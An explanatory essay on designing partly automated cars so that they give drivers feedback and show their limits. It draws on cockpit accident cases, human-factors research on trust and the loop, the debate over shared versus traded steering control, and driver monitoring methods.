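# Designing automation that gives operators performance feedback and explains its own limits

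## Why partly automated machines leave their operators uninformed

A partly automated machine does most of its work by itself and relies on a person, the operator, for the rest. Airliners and paper mills have run this way for decades. The arrangement is newer in cars, but it is spreading. In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced a system for Germany and the US that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorways (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). The company says drivers must always be ready to take over.

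A driver who does not know that the machine is close to its limit cannot prepare for it to reach that limit. Well before cars had this problem, psychologists worked out why operators so often lack this knowledge, mostly by studying cockpits and control rooms.

### Too little feedback rather than too much automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989; published in 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that automation performs well in normal conditions but gives its human supervisors too little feedback, so when conditions exceed what the equipment can handle, they first have to find out what is going on. A common explanation of industrial accidents is that too much automation takes people out of the work, erodes their skills and leaves them helpless when it fails. Norman accepted that these problems occur but attributed them to poor feedback rather than too much automation.

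One of Norman's cases is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on February 19, 1985, with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the fullest account. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet on autopilot when, at about 10:11 Pacific time, the automatic throttles commanded more power. The outermost engine on the right did not respond, and it flamed out a minute and a half later.

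With thrust missing on the right, an aircraft swings and rolls to the right. Pilots learn to counter this with the rudder. The autopilot had no control over the rudder, so it kept the aircraft almost level by turning the control wheel to the left, by about 7 degrees at 10:12:30, about 20 degrees by 10:13:10, and 22.9 degrees, its limit, at 10:13:43. Airspeed kept falling, and the right wing then began to drop. The bank had reached 23 degrees by 10:14:33 and 64 degrees by 10:14:50, when the captain, who was watching the airspeed, switched off the autopilot to push the nose down by hand. The aircraft rolled through almost a full circle and dived. The captain regained stable flight at about 9,500 feet, with large parts of the tail surfaces gone and two people seriously injured.

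Norman imagined one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer to fly manually. For the captain, both arrangements are automation. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably have said, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and the captain would have looked for the reason. The autopilot made the same corrections, but the only sign of them was the angle of the wheel.

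The NTSB found that the flight engineer had told the captain about the engine, and that more than three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. Norman's short retelling leaves the impression that the crew discovered the trouble only when the autopilot could correct no further. The captain did not know how much correction the autopilot was applying. The wheel's angle would have shown this, but the captain did not regularly scan the wheel. This makes the case more useful to a designer, because a continuous indication of how much correction the autopilot was applying, and how much it had left, would have told the crew something that a warning of engine failure would not.

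The Board attributed the accident to the captain's distraction, failure to monitor the instruments and over-reliance on the autopilot, although it also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The Board's reading has some merit, because for most of the last minute the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator, showed the growing bank and the captain did not look at it. But showing information on a panel is of little use unless something draws the operator's eye to it.

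Two further cases in Norman's paper bear on that difficulty. In one, an autopilot quietly compensated for a fuel leak that had put the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The crew found the leak because the second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading, which prompted the captain to look around and notice the cocked wheel. In an informal simulator re-creation that Norman took part in, the second officer again missed the wheel, despite having read the accident report. The other case, which involved no automation, was a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anything. Norman took the crash as proof that silence causes the harm, whether it comes from a machine or a person. The crash also suggests that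 a human colleague is a less dependable standard than the thought experiment implies.

Norman considered automation dangerous when its intelligence is intermediate. Such automation can take over work that people used to do, but it cannot handle every abnormality or provide the continual feedback that people working together give each other. Norman proposed making it either less intelligent or more so. Norman conceded that any competent programmer could write a warning for an excessive wheel angle, but the next fault might be an unforeseen one in another system, and in 1989 no one knew how to solve the general case. Adding more alarms would not help, because each instrument had its own single threshold and buzzer, and the resulting noise was unreliable and irritating. A machine that commented on everything would also annoy operators, as a back-seat driver does.

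Designers understandably leave feedback out because the automation does not need it. An autopilot can hold the wings level whether or not anyone can see the effort involved. About fifteen years after the published version, *Problem of Automation* (1990), Norman put its abstract online and added that it was still relevant, "especially as automation moves into the auto industry."

### What remains for the operator

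*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described the same arrangement from the operator's side. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and steps in when it fails.

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour figure should not be applied directly to a busy road, where a good deal happens. An empty motorway at night, with the car holding its lane and speed, is closer to the conditions Bainbridge described.

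Operators can struggle to take over from a machine because manual skill fades without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. An expert who has spent months monitoring may therefore handle the controls like a beginner just when something has gone wrong and the task demands more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the present state of the process. A driver who must suddenly take the wheel may have only seconds to do this, whereas Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

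Two years before Flight 006, Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems watch for unusual movements in what they control, and that they fail obviously. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Airlines can send their pilots to a simulator, but carmakers can't make their customers train, so the car itself has more to explain.

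### What the driver must do at each level

How much these problems affect a particular car depends on what it requires of the driver. The industry's terms for this come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a revision of a standard first published in 2014. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 3 matter most here, because at Levels 4 and 5 the car never requires a person to take over. A plain-language chart in PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the duties and some examples.

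At Level 0, the car only warns the driver or helps briefly, as automatic emergency braking does. At Level 1, it continuously helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it handles both at once, but the person is still driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the person must drive when the car requests it. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the driver's role at Levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor."

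SAE's older summary, *Automated driving*, draws a key distinction between Levels 2 and 3 that is easy to misjudge from the driver's seat. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road; taking the hands off the wheel is not enough to make a car Level 3. Mercedes-Benz was the first German luxury maker to offer Level 3 and has since backed away from it, according to the Israeli car site icar's *מרצדס מסבירה מדוע ההבטחה לנהיגה אוטונומית הקדימה את זמנה* (2026). One car can also operate at different levels depending on which feature is on, so a driver's duties can change in the middle of a journey while the road looks the same. The levels describe how the work is divided but don't measure whether the driver has understood the division.

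### Terms for what the operator knows

A mental model is an operator's working idea of what the automation does, when it works and when it fails. Norman held that people build this model entirely from the information they get from the system, its surroundings and their instructions. A driver who has used lane centering only on freshly painted motorways may come to believe that the car follows the road, when it actually follows the painted lines. Nothing will correct this belief until the car reaches a stretch where the paint has worn off.

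Trust depends on such beliefs but is distinct from them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and encourages misuse, as when a driver reads messages because the car has steered well for an hour. Distrust falls short of that capability and leads to disuse, as when a driver switches off a reliable emergency braking system after one false alarm. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust follows changes in capability. A driver who relies on lane centering equally in sunshine and heavy rain has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average.

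An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow what the machine and its surroundings are doing. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) traced an early use of the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control and found that later writers disagreed about whether it meant that the person had stopped steering or had stopped paying attention. Their own definition covers both physical control and monitoring, and includes a middle state. A driver who steers and watches the road is in the loop, one who lets the car steer but keeps watching is on the loop, and one who lets the car steer while looking at a phone is out of the loop. Experiments around 1980 found that pilots outside the manual control loop were slower to notice changes in how an aircraft responded. For drivers, Merat and colleagues wrote that a link between more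 automation and poorer intervention was commonly suggested but still lacked concrete evidence.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector works, whether it monitors the road or the driver. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that it reports. Specificity is the share of problem-free moments in which it raises no alarm. Suppose a camera judges 1,000 short stretches of driving, and the driver is distracted in 20 of them. At 90 percent sensitivity, the camera catches 18 of these and misses 2. At 95 percent specificity, it raises 49 false alarms over the 980 attentive stretches. Only 18 of the driver's 67 alerts are right, so the driver may reasonably start to ignore them. Raising specificity to 99 percent would cut the false alarms to about 10. When real problems are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alerts than true ones, which partly explains why the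 cockpit alarms of the 1980s annoyed people as much as they helped.

### The loop as a designer sees it

In control theory, a loop consists of a desired state, a means of moving toward it, and feedback that compares the actual state with the desired one. Manual driving has one such loop, which includes the driver. A partly automated car needs a second loop between the driver and the machine. The car will hold its lane without this second loop, so the designer has to build it deliberately.

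On a motorway, a camera might estimate whether the driver is looking at the road. The car gives the driver feedback on how they are doing, with a reminder when their eyes stray or a summary once they have parked. It also reports its own limits, for instance by showing that it is having trouble detecting the lane markings ahead. If the driver does not react, the car helps, and it may eventually take over by slowing down. The driver also gives the car feedback, for instance by steering it back when it heads for the wrong lane at roadworks. The exchange resembles a partnership, but at Level 2 it is unequal because the driver remains responsible for errors the car has not detected and must notice them before correcting them.

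## Dividing control between driver and automation

A designer first has to decide what the car will do and what the driver will do. Listing tasks for each is not enough, because each side's work depends on the other's. If the car steers while the driver watches for trouble, a change in how the car steers also changes the driver's job. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) call this interdependence and build a method for designing robots around it. In one of their examples, a guide dog leads a blind person, who then has a new need to control where the dog goes. Lane centering similarly relieves drivers of steering but gives them a new need to know whether the car is still steering properly.

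### What members of a team owe each other

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) draws on research on human teams to set out four requirements for people who coordinate their actions. They must agree to work together, usually without saying so, an agreement the paper calls the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict each other's actions. They must be able to direct each other, so that one can change what another is doing when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

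*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a longer chapter by several of the same researchers, draws on the linguist Herbert Clark's work on conversation and describes common ground as a process of checking and repairing what people think they both know. It opens with a case from an operating room. A senior anesthesiologist walks back in, looks at the monitors and remarks that the patient's heart is racing. The junior colleague answers that this is better than a slow one. The heart had first slowed down, and the junior's treatment had then pushed the rate too high. The short reply was enough to correct the senior doctor's understanding of what had happened, because both knew the procedure and the jargon.

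The chapter divides common ground into what the parties knew at the start, what has happened since, and the current state of the activity. For a driver, this could mean knowing what the car can do in general, that it has lost the lane markings twice in the past ten minutes, and whether it detects them now. A driver who has spent those ten minutes on the phone still knows what the car can do in general, but not that it lost the markings or whether it detects them now.

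The Basic Compact also requires each party to tell the other when it stops taking part. In another of the chapter's examples, Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way, and neither may leave the convoy without telling the other. If Bob makes one wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. By this standard, a silent failure is a serious fault even when the car is still in its lane, because the automation has stopped doing its part and the driver has no reason to take over. Drivers can also drop out without notice, such as by falling asleep, so the car needs some way to detect it.

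Klein, Woods and colleagues list ten challenges for automation, including making its status and intentions obvious, interpreting signals from its human partners and helping to direct their attention. One of their cases, in which automation invisibly compensates for ice on a wing, resembles Flight 006. They want automation to signal when it is having trouble or nearing the limit of its authority. They doubt that fixed alarm thresholds can do this, since these tend to trigger too early or too late. Every signal also takes the receiver time and effort to process, so another challenge is to limit the work that coordination requires.

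### Three demands on a car

Johnson and colleagues reduce these ideas to three practical engineering requirements: observability, predictability and directability. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) applies these requirements, along with timeliness, to driving.

Observability means that the driver can tell what the system is doing and whether it is receiving the information it needs. The driver should be able to see in one short glance whether the automation is steering, whether it is controlling speed and whether it detects the lane. The car should also make a sound when any of these changes, because the driver is supposed to be looking at the road. Carsten and Martens found this feedback inadequate in some cars on sale at the time. On the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a small steering wheel symbol turned from green to grey when lane centering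 was on but not working properly, a change that an attentive driver would notice only by chance. Better symbols would not fully solve the problem, because a system can indicate that it has found the lane markings and still drive out of the lane.

A predictable car lets the driver judge whether the automation can handle each situation they meet. This is hard to judge on curves, for example. A car may take a motorway bend well because a vehicle in front has slowed it down, then fail in the same bend at a higher speed. A driver who saw it succeed has good reason to expect it to succeed again. Carsten and Martens recommend that the software prevent drivers from switching the system on where it does not work well, because a warning in the manual is not enough. This makes the system available on fewer roads but gives the driver a simpler rule to learn. Making automation adapt to its user can involve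 a similar trade-off, because Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that more adaptable machines can be less predictable.

Directability is the ability of the driver and the automation to influence each other's actions. A driver passing a wide truck may want to move half a meter to the left while the car keeps helping. If the driver has to switch the system off to do this, the driver can stop it but has little ability to direct it. The car also needs to influence the driver, for instance by drawing attention to a hazard.

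All of this has to happen early enough to be useful. A driver with their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road needs less notice than one who has not been steering or watching the road, so the amount of warning a car must give depends on what the designer has allowed the driver to do.

Carsten and Martens also list six goals for the interface, which they take to include the pedals, the steering wheel and the way the car moves. It should help the driver understand what the automation can do and is doing, calibrate trust, keep attention at the right level, minimize surprises, provide comfort and be usable. These goals can conflict. In their model, a more reliable system increases comfort and trust but reduces attention and slows the driver's response when something goes wrong.

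For Level 2, they recommend that drivers keep their hands on the wheel almost all the time, because people who are allowed to let go assume they can also stop watching the road. In an earlier simulator experiment by Carsten and others, drivers with automated steering and speed control watched a video for 43 percent of their motorway time, although nobody had encouraged them to. Drivers face no danger in a simulator, so that figure may be too high for real roads. Several carmakers nevertheless allow hands-free driving at Level 2, so they rely more on cameras to check drivers' attention.

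### Norman's alternative division

In 1990, Donald Norman blamed poor feedback for the trouble with automation. In a keynote talk, *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), he went further and questioned how work is divided between people and machines. He thought the usual levels of automation reflect the habit of automating as much as possible and leaving the rest to people, which Bainbridge had criticized.

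Norman proposed starting from what people do well and having the driver collaborate with the automation instead of supervising it. People are good at recognizing patterns, dealing with the unexpected and setting goals, while machines are good at precise, repeated control. The driver would keep deciding where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, and the automation would work out how much to steer, brake and accelerate. Because the driver would always be making decisions, Norman expected the driver to stay in the loop.

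This would probably keep drivers better informed about the route and the traffic. It is less clear whether it would prepare them for a sudden steering failure, and Norman's talk includes no experiment on this. Someone who chose a lane thirty seconds ago may have no hand on the wheel, and at 100 km/h a car travels more than 50 meters in two seconds. By Merat and colleagues' definition, such a driver is at best on the loop.

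### Whether a car can be a teammate

Some researchers regard machines as tools and think that calling them teammates misleads users. In a passage from the book *Human-Centered AI* that appeared online as *Hitting the Books*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman accepts that a perfect teammate sounds appealing but asks whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed." Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that human teams depend on.

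The metaphor may also mislead designers. In SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thinks it encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do better, such as sensing things people can't. In the same article, Lionel Robert, an information systems researcher, warns that people may misuse robots they treat as peers. Sarkar (2023) also prefers "tool" to "collaborator" for AI in general, but largely because talk of collaboration hides the human labor behind AI, a concern with little bearing on driving.

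Klein, Woods and colleagues conceded that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. At best, they wrote, a machine might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking things literally and anticipating poorly. They meant their challenges partly as a warning about how technology can disrupt coordination. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the choice between tool and teammate "quite sterile" and suggest thinking of the machine as a sidekick.

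For cars, the critics' strongest argument against the teammate metaphor concerns what drivers are told. Carsten and Martens think that Tesla's choice of the name Autopilot for a Level 2 system may have contributed to a fatal crash in Florida in 2016. But the demands that a car be observable, predictable and directable don't depend on the metaphor, since an ordinary steering wheel meets all three. Designers can use the research on teams as a checklist while telling drivers plainly that the car is a machine they have to supervise.

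### Taking turns or steering together

To make automation directable, designers must choose how it and the driver divide the steering. Under traded control, the driver and automation take turns, while under shared control they do the same task at the same time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 and notes that many writers use "shared control" loosely for any arrangement in which a person backs up imperfect automation. A warning does not count as shared control, since the driver still does all the steering. One car can use both kinds of control, as when a driver trades control of speed with adaptive cruise control and shares control of steering with a lane-keeping system that nudges the wheel.

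The best-studied form is haptic shared control, in which the driver feels what the automation is doing through the wheel. The software plans a path, usually from a camera's view of the lane, and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. A motor then applies a torque, or turning force, that pulls the wheel toward that angle. Drivers can tell from the direction and strength of the pull where the automation is about to steer, and they can go along with it or push against it. The steering wheel remains connected to the front wheels, so the driver and the motor together determine where the car goes. If the driver overpowers the motor, the system stays on and keeps pulling, and some designs use the driver's correction to adjust the planned path.

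A simple model shows how the strength of this guidance divides authority. Suppose that the driver and the motor each act like a spring, pulling harder the further the wheel is from the angle they are aiming for. Call the stiffness of the driver's spring D and that of the motor's spring G. The two torques on the wheel are then:

driver's torque = D × (driver's angle − wheel angle)

motor's torque = G × (automation's angle − wheel angle)

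Leaving aside the wheel's natural tendency to return to the center, it comes to rest where the two torques add up to zero. That happens at a weighted average of the two angles:

wheel angle = (D × driver's angle + G × automation's angle) ÷ (D + G)

The automation's share of the authority is G ÷ (D + G). Suppose the driver wants to steer 10 degrees left to avoid a motorcyclist the automation has not detected, so its target angle is still 0 degrees, straight ahead. Suppose also that the driver's stiffness is 0.3 newton meters per degree. One newton meter is about the torque produced by hanging a half-kilogram weight from the rim of a steering wheel.

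| Guidance stiffness (Nm per degree) | Automation's share of authority | Where the wheel settles | Torque each side applies | Torque the driver needs to reach 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak) | 25% | 7.5 degrees | 0.75 Nm | 1 Nm |
| 0.3 (equal to the driver's) | 50% | 5 degrees | 1.5 Nm | 3 Nm |
| 0.9 (strong) | 75% | 2.5 degrees | 2.25 Nm | 9 Nm |

With weak guidance, the driver gets through most of the maneuver and can finish it with little effort, but with strong guidance the car barely turns unless the driver pushes very hard. Drivers can also shift authority by tightening their grip, which raises D, or by letting go, which reduces D to zero and leaves the motor to steer alone. When the driver is the one making the mistake, such as drifting out of the lane, strong guidance corrects more of the error. No single setting is right for both cases, and the designer usually has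 to choose one without knowing whether the driver or the automation will be wrong.

Conflict arises whenever the two angles differ enough for the driver to feel the motor working against them. This can happen without an error by either side. The automation may steer toward the center of the lane while the driver prefers to keep further from a truck, or it may begin to overtake when the driver would rather stay behind. Software that predicts the driver's intentions can reduce these conflicts but not eliminate them.

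In the motorcyclist example, a traded system's motor stops applying torque once the driver's torque passes a threshold, and the driver reaches 10 degrees without resistance. The driver then steers alone, perhaps unexpectedly, until the automation resumes. Authority therefore switches all at once instead of shifting gradually as it does under shared control.

### The debate over which is safer

The paper by de Winter and colleagues grew out of ten years of classroom debates between its authors, who keep their opposing positions in the paper. They begin with six known pitfalls of automation. Operators lose track of the situation or the system's mode, lose their skills, go suddenly from too little work to too much, take more risks when safety improves, rely on the automation when they shouldn't, or don't use it when they should.

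David Abbink argues that these pitfalls come from the decision to trade control rather than share it. A driver whose hands feel the steering continuously has something to do, stays in practice and can sense the automation's limits. Airlines can trade control because their pilots are selected and trained, work in pairs and usually have more time to react, while drivers have none of these advantages. As evidence, Abbink cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, but all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off it.

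Joost de Winter replies that such a failure, at the worst possible moment and with an uninformed driver, is rare, and that the everyday benefits of sharing are small. In a study on a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed on average 8.7 cm from the center of the lane when steering manually and 7.4 cm with haptic guidance. Automation can keep to the center more accurately than people can, so there is little reason to involve the driver if accuracy is the aim. The same study found that people drove faster with the guidance, at 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7 km/h, which offsets some of its safety benefit. De Winter also doubts that drivers can always feel the system. When they follow its path closely, the motor makes almost no corrections, and they may not notice whether it is on.

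De Winter's strongest numbers are estimates for emergencies, based on a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which automation swerved to avoid a pedestrian, either by itself or through haptic guidance. Assuming the automation steered correctly in 99 percent of 1,000 emergencies and into oncoming traffic in 1 percent, De Winter estimated 10 collisions with the automation in full control, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The torque model explains this order, because with weaker guidance the outcome depends more on a driver who may react late or turn the wrong way.

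Abbink tried to exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they act only when it is too late for the driver to respond, and nobody drives expecting them to act. De Winter calls this protecting a theory by removing the counterexample. Abbink's distinction seems reasonable for routine driving, since overreliance builds up during hours of uneventful use, which automatic emergency braking doesn't have. But De Winter's figures rule out the broader claim that keeping the driver involved is always safer.

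Both sides lack direct evidence. Most studies of shared control compare it with manual driving, and de Winter and colleagues found only a few that compare it with traded control. In one of these, by Petermeijer and others, the same control software guided a car very close to a parked one on a test track under both arrangements. Drivers who traded control took over and switched the automation off. Those who shared control could correct the automation while it stayed on, but felt the wheel pushing back. Both outcomes are annoying, but the drivers preferred sharing. Petermeijer, who comments on the other two authors' arguments, also points out that there is little evidence for Abbink's central assumption. After long use, a driver could have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else.

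Petermeijer argues that whether driver and car should take turns or share control depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the automation can give. They can take turns on a simple, well-structured road, where the car can ask for help early or bring itself to safety. Where the automation's limits are unclear and failures come suddenly, the driver needs to already be steering with the car. In very complex places, such as a city center with mixed traffic, even shared control may have to give way to manual driving. Petermeijer presents the curves behind this argument as hypothetical, and better automation would shift them.

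This suggests a rule based on who is responsible for noticing a failure. Level 3 automation should trade control, since the car monitors the road and warns the driver when to take over. The 2021 Mercedes-Benz system traded control this way at up to 60 km/h on certain motorways, with ten seconds' warning. The case for sharing control is much stronger at Level 2, where the driver has to notice failures that the car has missed, often within a second or two. Abbink accepts the first half of this rule, writing that traded control is best once carmakers take responsibility for what the automation does.

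### What owners say they would do

Some cars on sale fall between the two designs. They steer themselves but let the driver make adjustments, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organization, calls cooperative steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep working when the driver moves the car within its lane. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop centering the car when the driver does this. A Tesla driver must then switch the system back on, while the GM system can resume by itself once the driver returns to the center of the lane and stops steering. Each pair includes one hands-free system (BlueCruise and Super Cruise) and one that requires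 hands on the wheel, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain the survey's results.

The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said how they would act. In one, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In another, the pickup had been weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less willing than the other group to continue hands-free in the first case, and 48 percent less willing in the second. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about hands-free driving. Cooperative owners were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 36 percent on the empty road, 26 percent beside the steady pickup, and 29 percent beside the weaving one.

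Most owners believed that their system would tolerate steering, including many whose system did not, so the difference in their answers probably didn't come from knowing how the car worked. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become less willing to step in when they have to keep reactivating the system. This fits the idea that drivers learn from how the wheel responds even when their mental model is wrong.

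The survey relies on self-report, and what people say they would do when shown a video is weak evidence of what they do on a motorway. Carsten and Martens describe research by Miller and colleagues in which some people failed to intervene in simulated situations they had said the car could not handle, while others intervened in situations they had said it could. Owners also chose their cars, and people who like to steer may prefer certain makes. The percentages are relative, so they do not show how many drivers in either group would leave their hands off. However, the case for letting drivers adjust their position in the lane depends little on the survey, because the change requires little effort from drivers and makes the car more directable in any case.

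### A direct comparison in 2026

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have since compared the two forms of control in one experiment. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examines an ethical principle called meaningful human control. It requires that an automated system respond to the reasons of the people it affects or serves, and that at least one person be traceably responsible for its behavior. Level 2 cars make this principle hard to satisfy because the driver is responsible for a machine that does most of the driving. Abbink, who argued for shared control in 2022, co-wrote the study.

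Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, recruited from the university, used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could apply torque. Each drove once manually and then eight times with automation, four times with each form of control in random order. The car traveled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way country road, repeatedly overtaking slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. Participants could only steer. In every automated run, the car failed to account for one motorcyclist, without alerting the driver, and would crash unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the system was unfinished and might cause crashes.

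In the shared version, driver and motor could both turn the wheel at any time. In the traded version, the automation gave up control as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton meters and began to take it back after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. When the automation failed, drivers reacted much faster with shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Their maximum force was lower, and they kept a somewhat longer time to collision with the motorcyclist, by about a third of a standard deviation. Jerkiness of the ride and conflict did not differ detectably between the two versions. In an exploratory analysis, participants also rated shared control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car and working with it, but they felt about equally responsible in both versions.

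The difference in reaction time may partly reflect how George and colleagues measured it. With traded control, a reaction began when the driver took authority from the automation. With shared control, it began when the driver's torque opposed the motor's, which can happen as soon as a hand already resting on the wheel resists an unexpected pull. Time to collision was defined the same way in both conditions, and shared control had a smaller advantage on that measure. The traded version also had no warnings or takeover requests, which a production car might provide, although a silent failure would not trigger them. Because a failure occurred in every run, participants had good reason to stay alert. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shared control makes it easier to step in, but it doesn't show whether a driver would still be paying attention after months without a problem.

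The study also measured conflict by multiplying the sizes of the driver's and the motor's torques when they point in opposite directions and both exceed 0.2 newton meters. For the three rows of the table above, the conflict is about 0.6, 2.3 and 5.1, so tripling the torque on each side makes it nine times as large. The more conflict there was in a run, the less participants agreed that the car had understood their intentions. This was the only predicted link between drivers' behavior and their ratings that the data confirmed. Contrary to prediction, drivers who reacted later tended to report having more control, so a driver's sense of control is a poor substitute for measuring what the driver can do.

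The car in the experiment followed a recorded path with fixed settings and had no model of the driver, so it did not understand anyone's intentions. George and colleagues point out that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make people feel understood. This would make a car more pleasant to use, but it also gives critics of the teammate metaphor a new example, because a carmaker could soften the guidance until the wheel felt cooperative while the car still failed to detect the same motorcyclists.

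## Measuring whether the driver is attentive

Shared steering makes it easier for a driver to step in, but only once the driver has noticed that something is wrong. Because no sensor measures noticing, a driver monitoring system measures things that usually go with it, such as where the eyes are pointing, and software applies a rule to judge whether the driver is attentive. In two fatal crashes in 2024, the software rated the drivers as attentive for the five seconds before impact.

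### What the car can sense

Most systems use a camera facing the driver. Software works out the angle of the head and, when the image is clear enough, the direction of the eyes. It needs both because people look away in two ways. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the rules by which a European safety organization scores new cars, calls them owl and lizard movements. In an owl movement, the driver turns the head, for instance toward the passenger window. In a lizard movement, the head stays still while the eyes drop to a screen, so a system that tracks only the head misses it.

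The camera also needs a clear view of the face. Under the protocol, it must work in bright sun and near darkness, for drivers aged 16 to 80 of any skin tone, and for people wearing face masks. It may fail if the driver has very dark sunglasses, a hat or a long fringe, but the car must then tell the driver within ten seconds. These conditions are demanding by past standards. *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms* describes an early road test of gaze tracking that excluded people with glasses, beards or heavy mascara.

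Closed eyelids are the most direct evidence of sleep. Euro NCAP treats a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep, three seconds as sleep, and six seconds as a sign that the driver is unresponsive. This evidence comes late, since a car at 120 km/h covers 100 meters in three seconds. Drowsiness is harder to detect before the driver falls asleep. Euro NCAP expects a system to recognize drowsiness by the time it passes level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. A driver whose eyes are open is probably awake but may not be paying attention.

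A torque sensor in the steering column detects the small forces that hands exert on the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford uses one in the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel. After 15 seconds without torque, the car shows an alert. The sensor is simple and does not depend on lighting, but it does not measure where the driver is looking.

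Steering and lane keeping can also reveal drowsiness, because sleepy people tend to steer unevenly and drift within the lane. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from variations in steering, but it works only while the driver steers manually. Once lane centering is on, the software mostly controls the car's position in the lane, so a driver who is falling asleep may not noticeably change it. Partial automation therefore removes this signal in the monotonous conditions where drivers are likely to need it.

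Physiological signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size change with effort and arousal, but they are hard to interpret on their own. Pupils also narrow in bright light, and an argument with a passenger may raise the driver's pulse. At best, these signals indicate how hard the driver is working, but not whether that effort is related to driving.

### Looking without taking it in

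With all of these methods, it is hard to detect a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. Such drivers often look around less, which can be measured with percent road center, the share of gaze that falls within a small circle around the direction in which the driver looks most often. The circle had a radius of 8 degrees in the Swedish study. Attentive drivers on real roads score about 70 to 80 percent, because they also check mirrors, signs and side roads. Trent Victor developed a rule, described by Kircher and colleagues, that treats less than 58 percent over a minute as visual distraction and more than 92 percent as a sign that the driver is thinking about something else.

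The upper limit catches a stare that any count of glances away would miss. But one simulator study that Kircher and colleagues cite found scores above 90 percent in ordinary driving, which would put many attentive people close to the limit. An empty motorway at night may also raise scores, since there is little to look at besides the road.

*Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* (2022) instead looks for changes in the timing of glances at the dashboard. In its field and simulator tests, people drove manually while doing a listening task. The pattern might not carry over to a car that controls its own speed, because drivers have less reason to check it.

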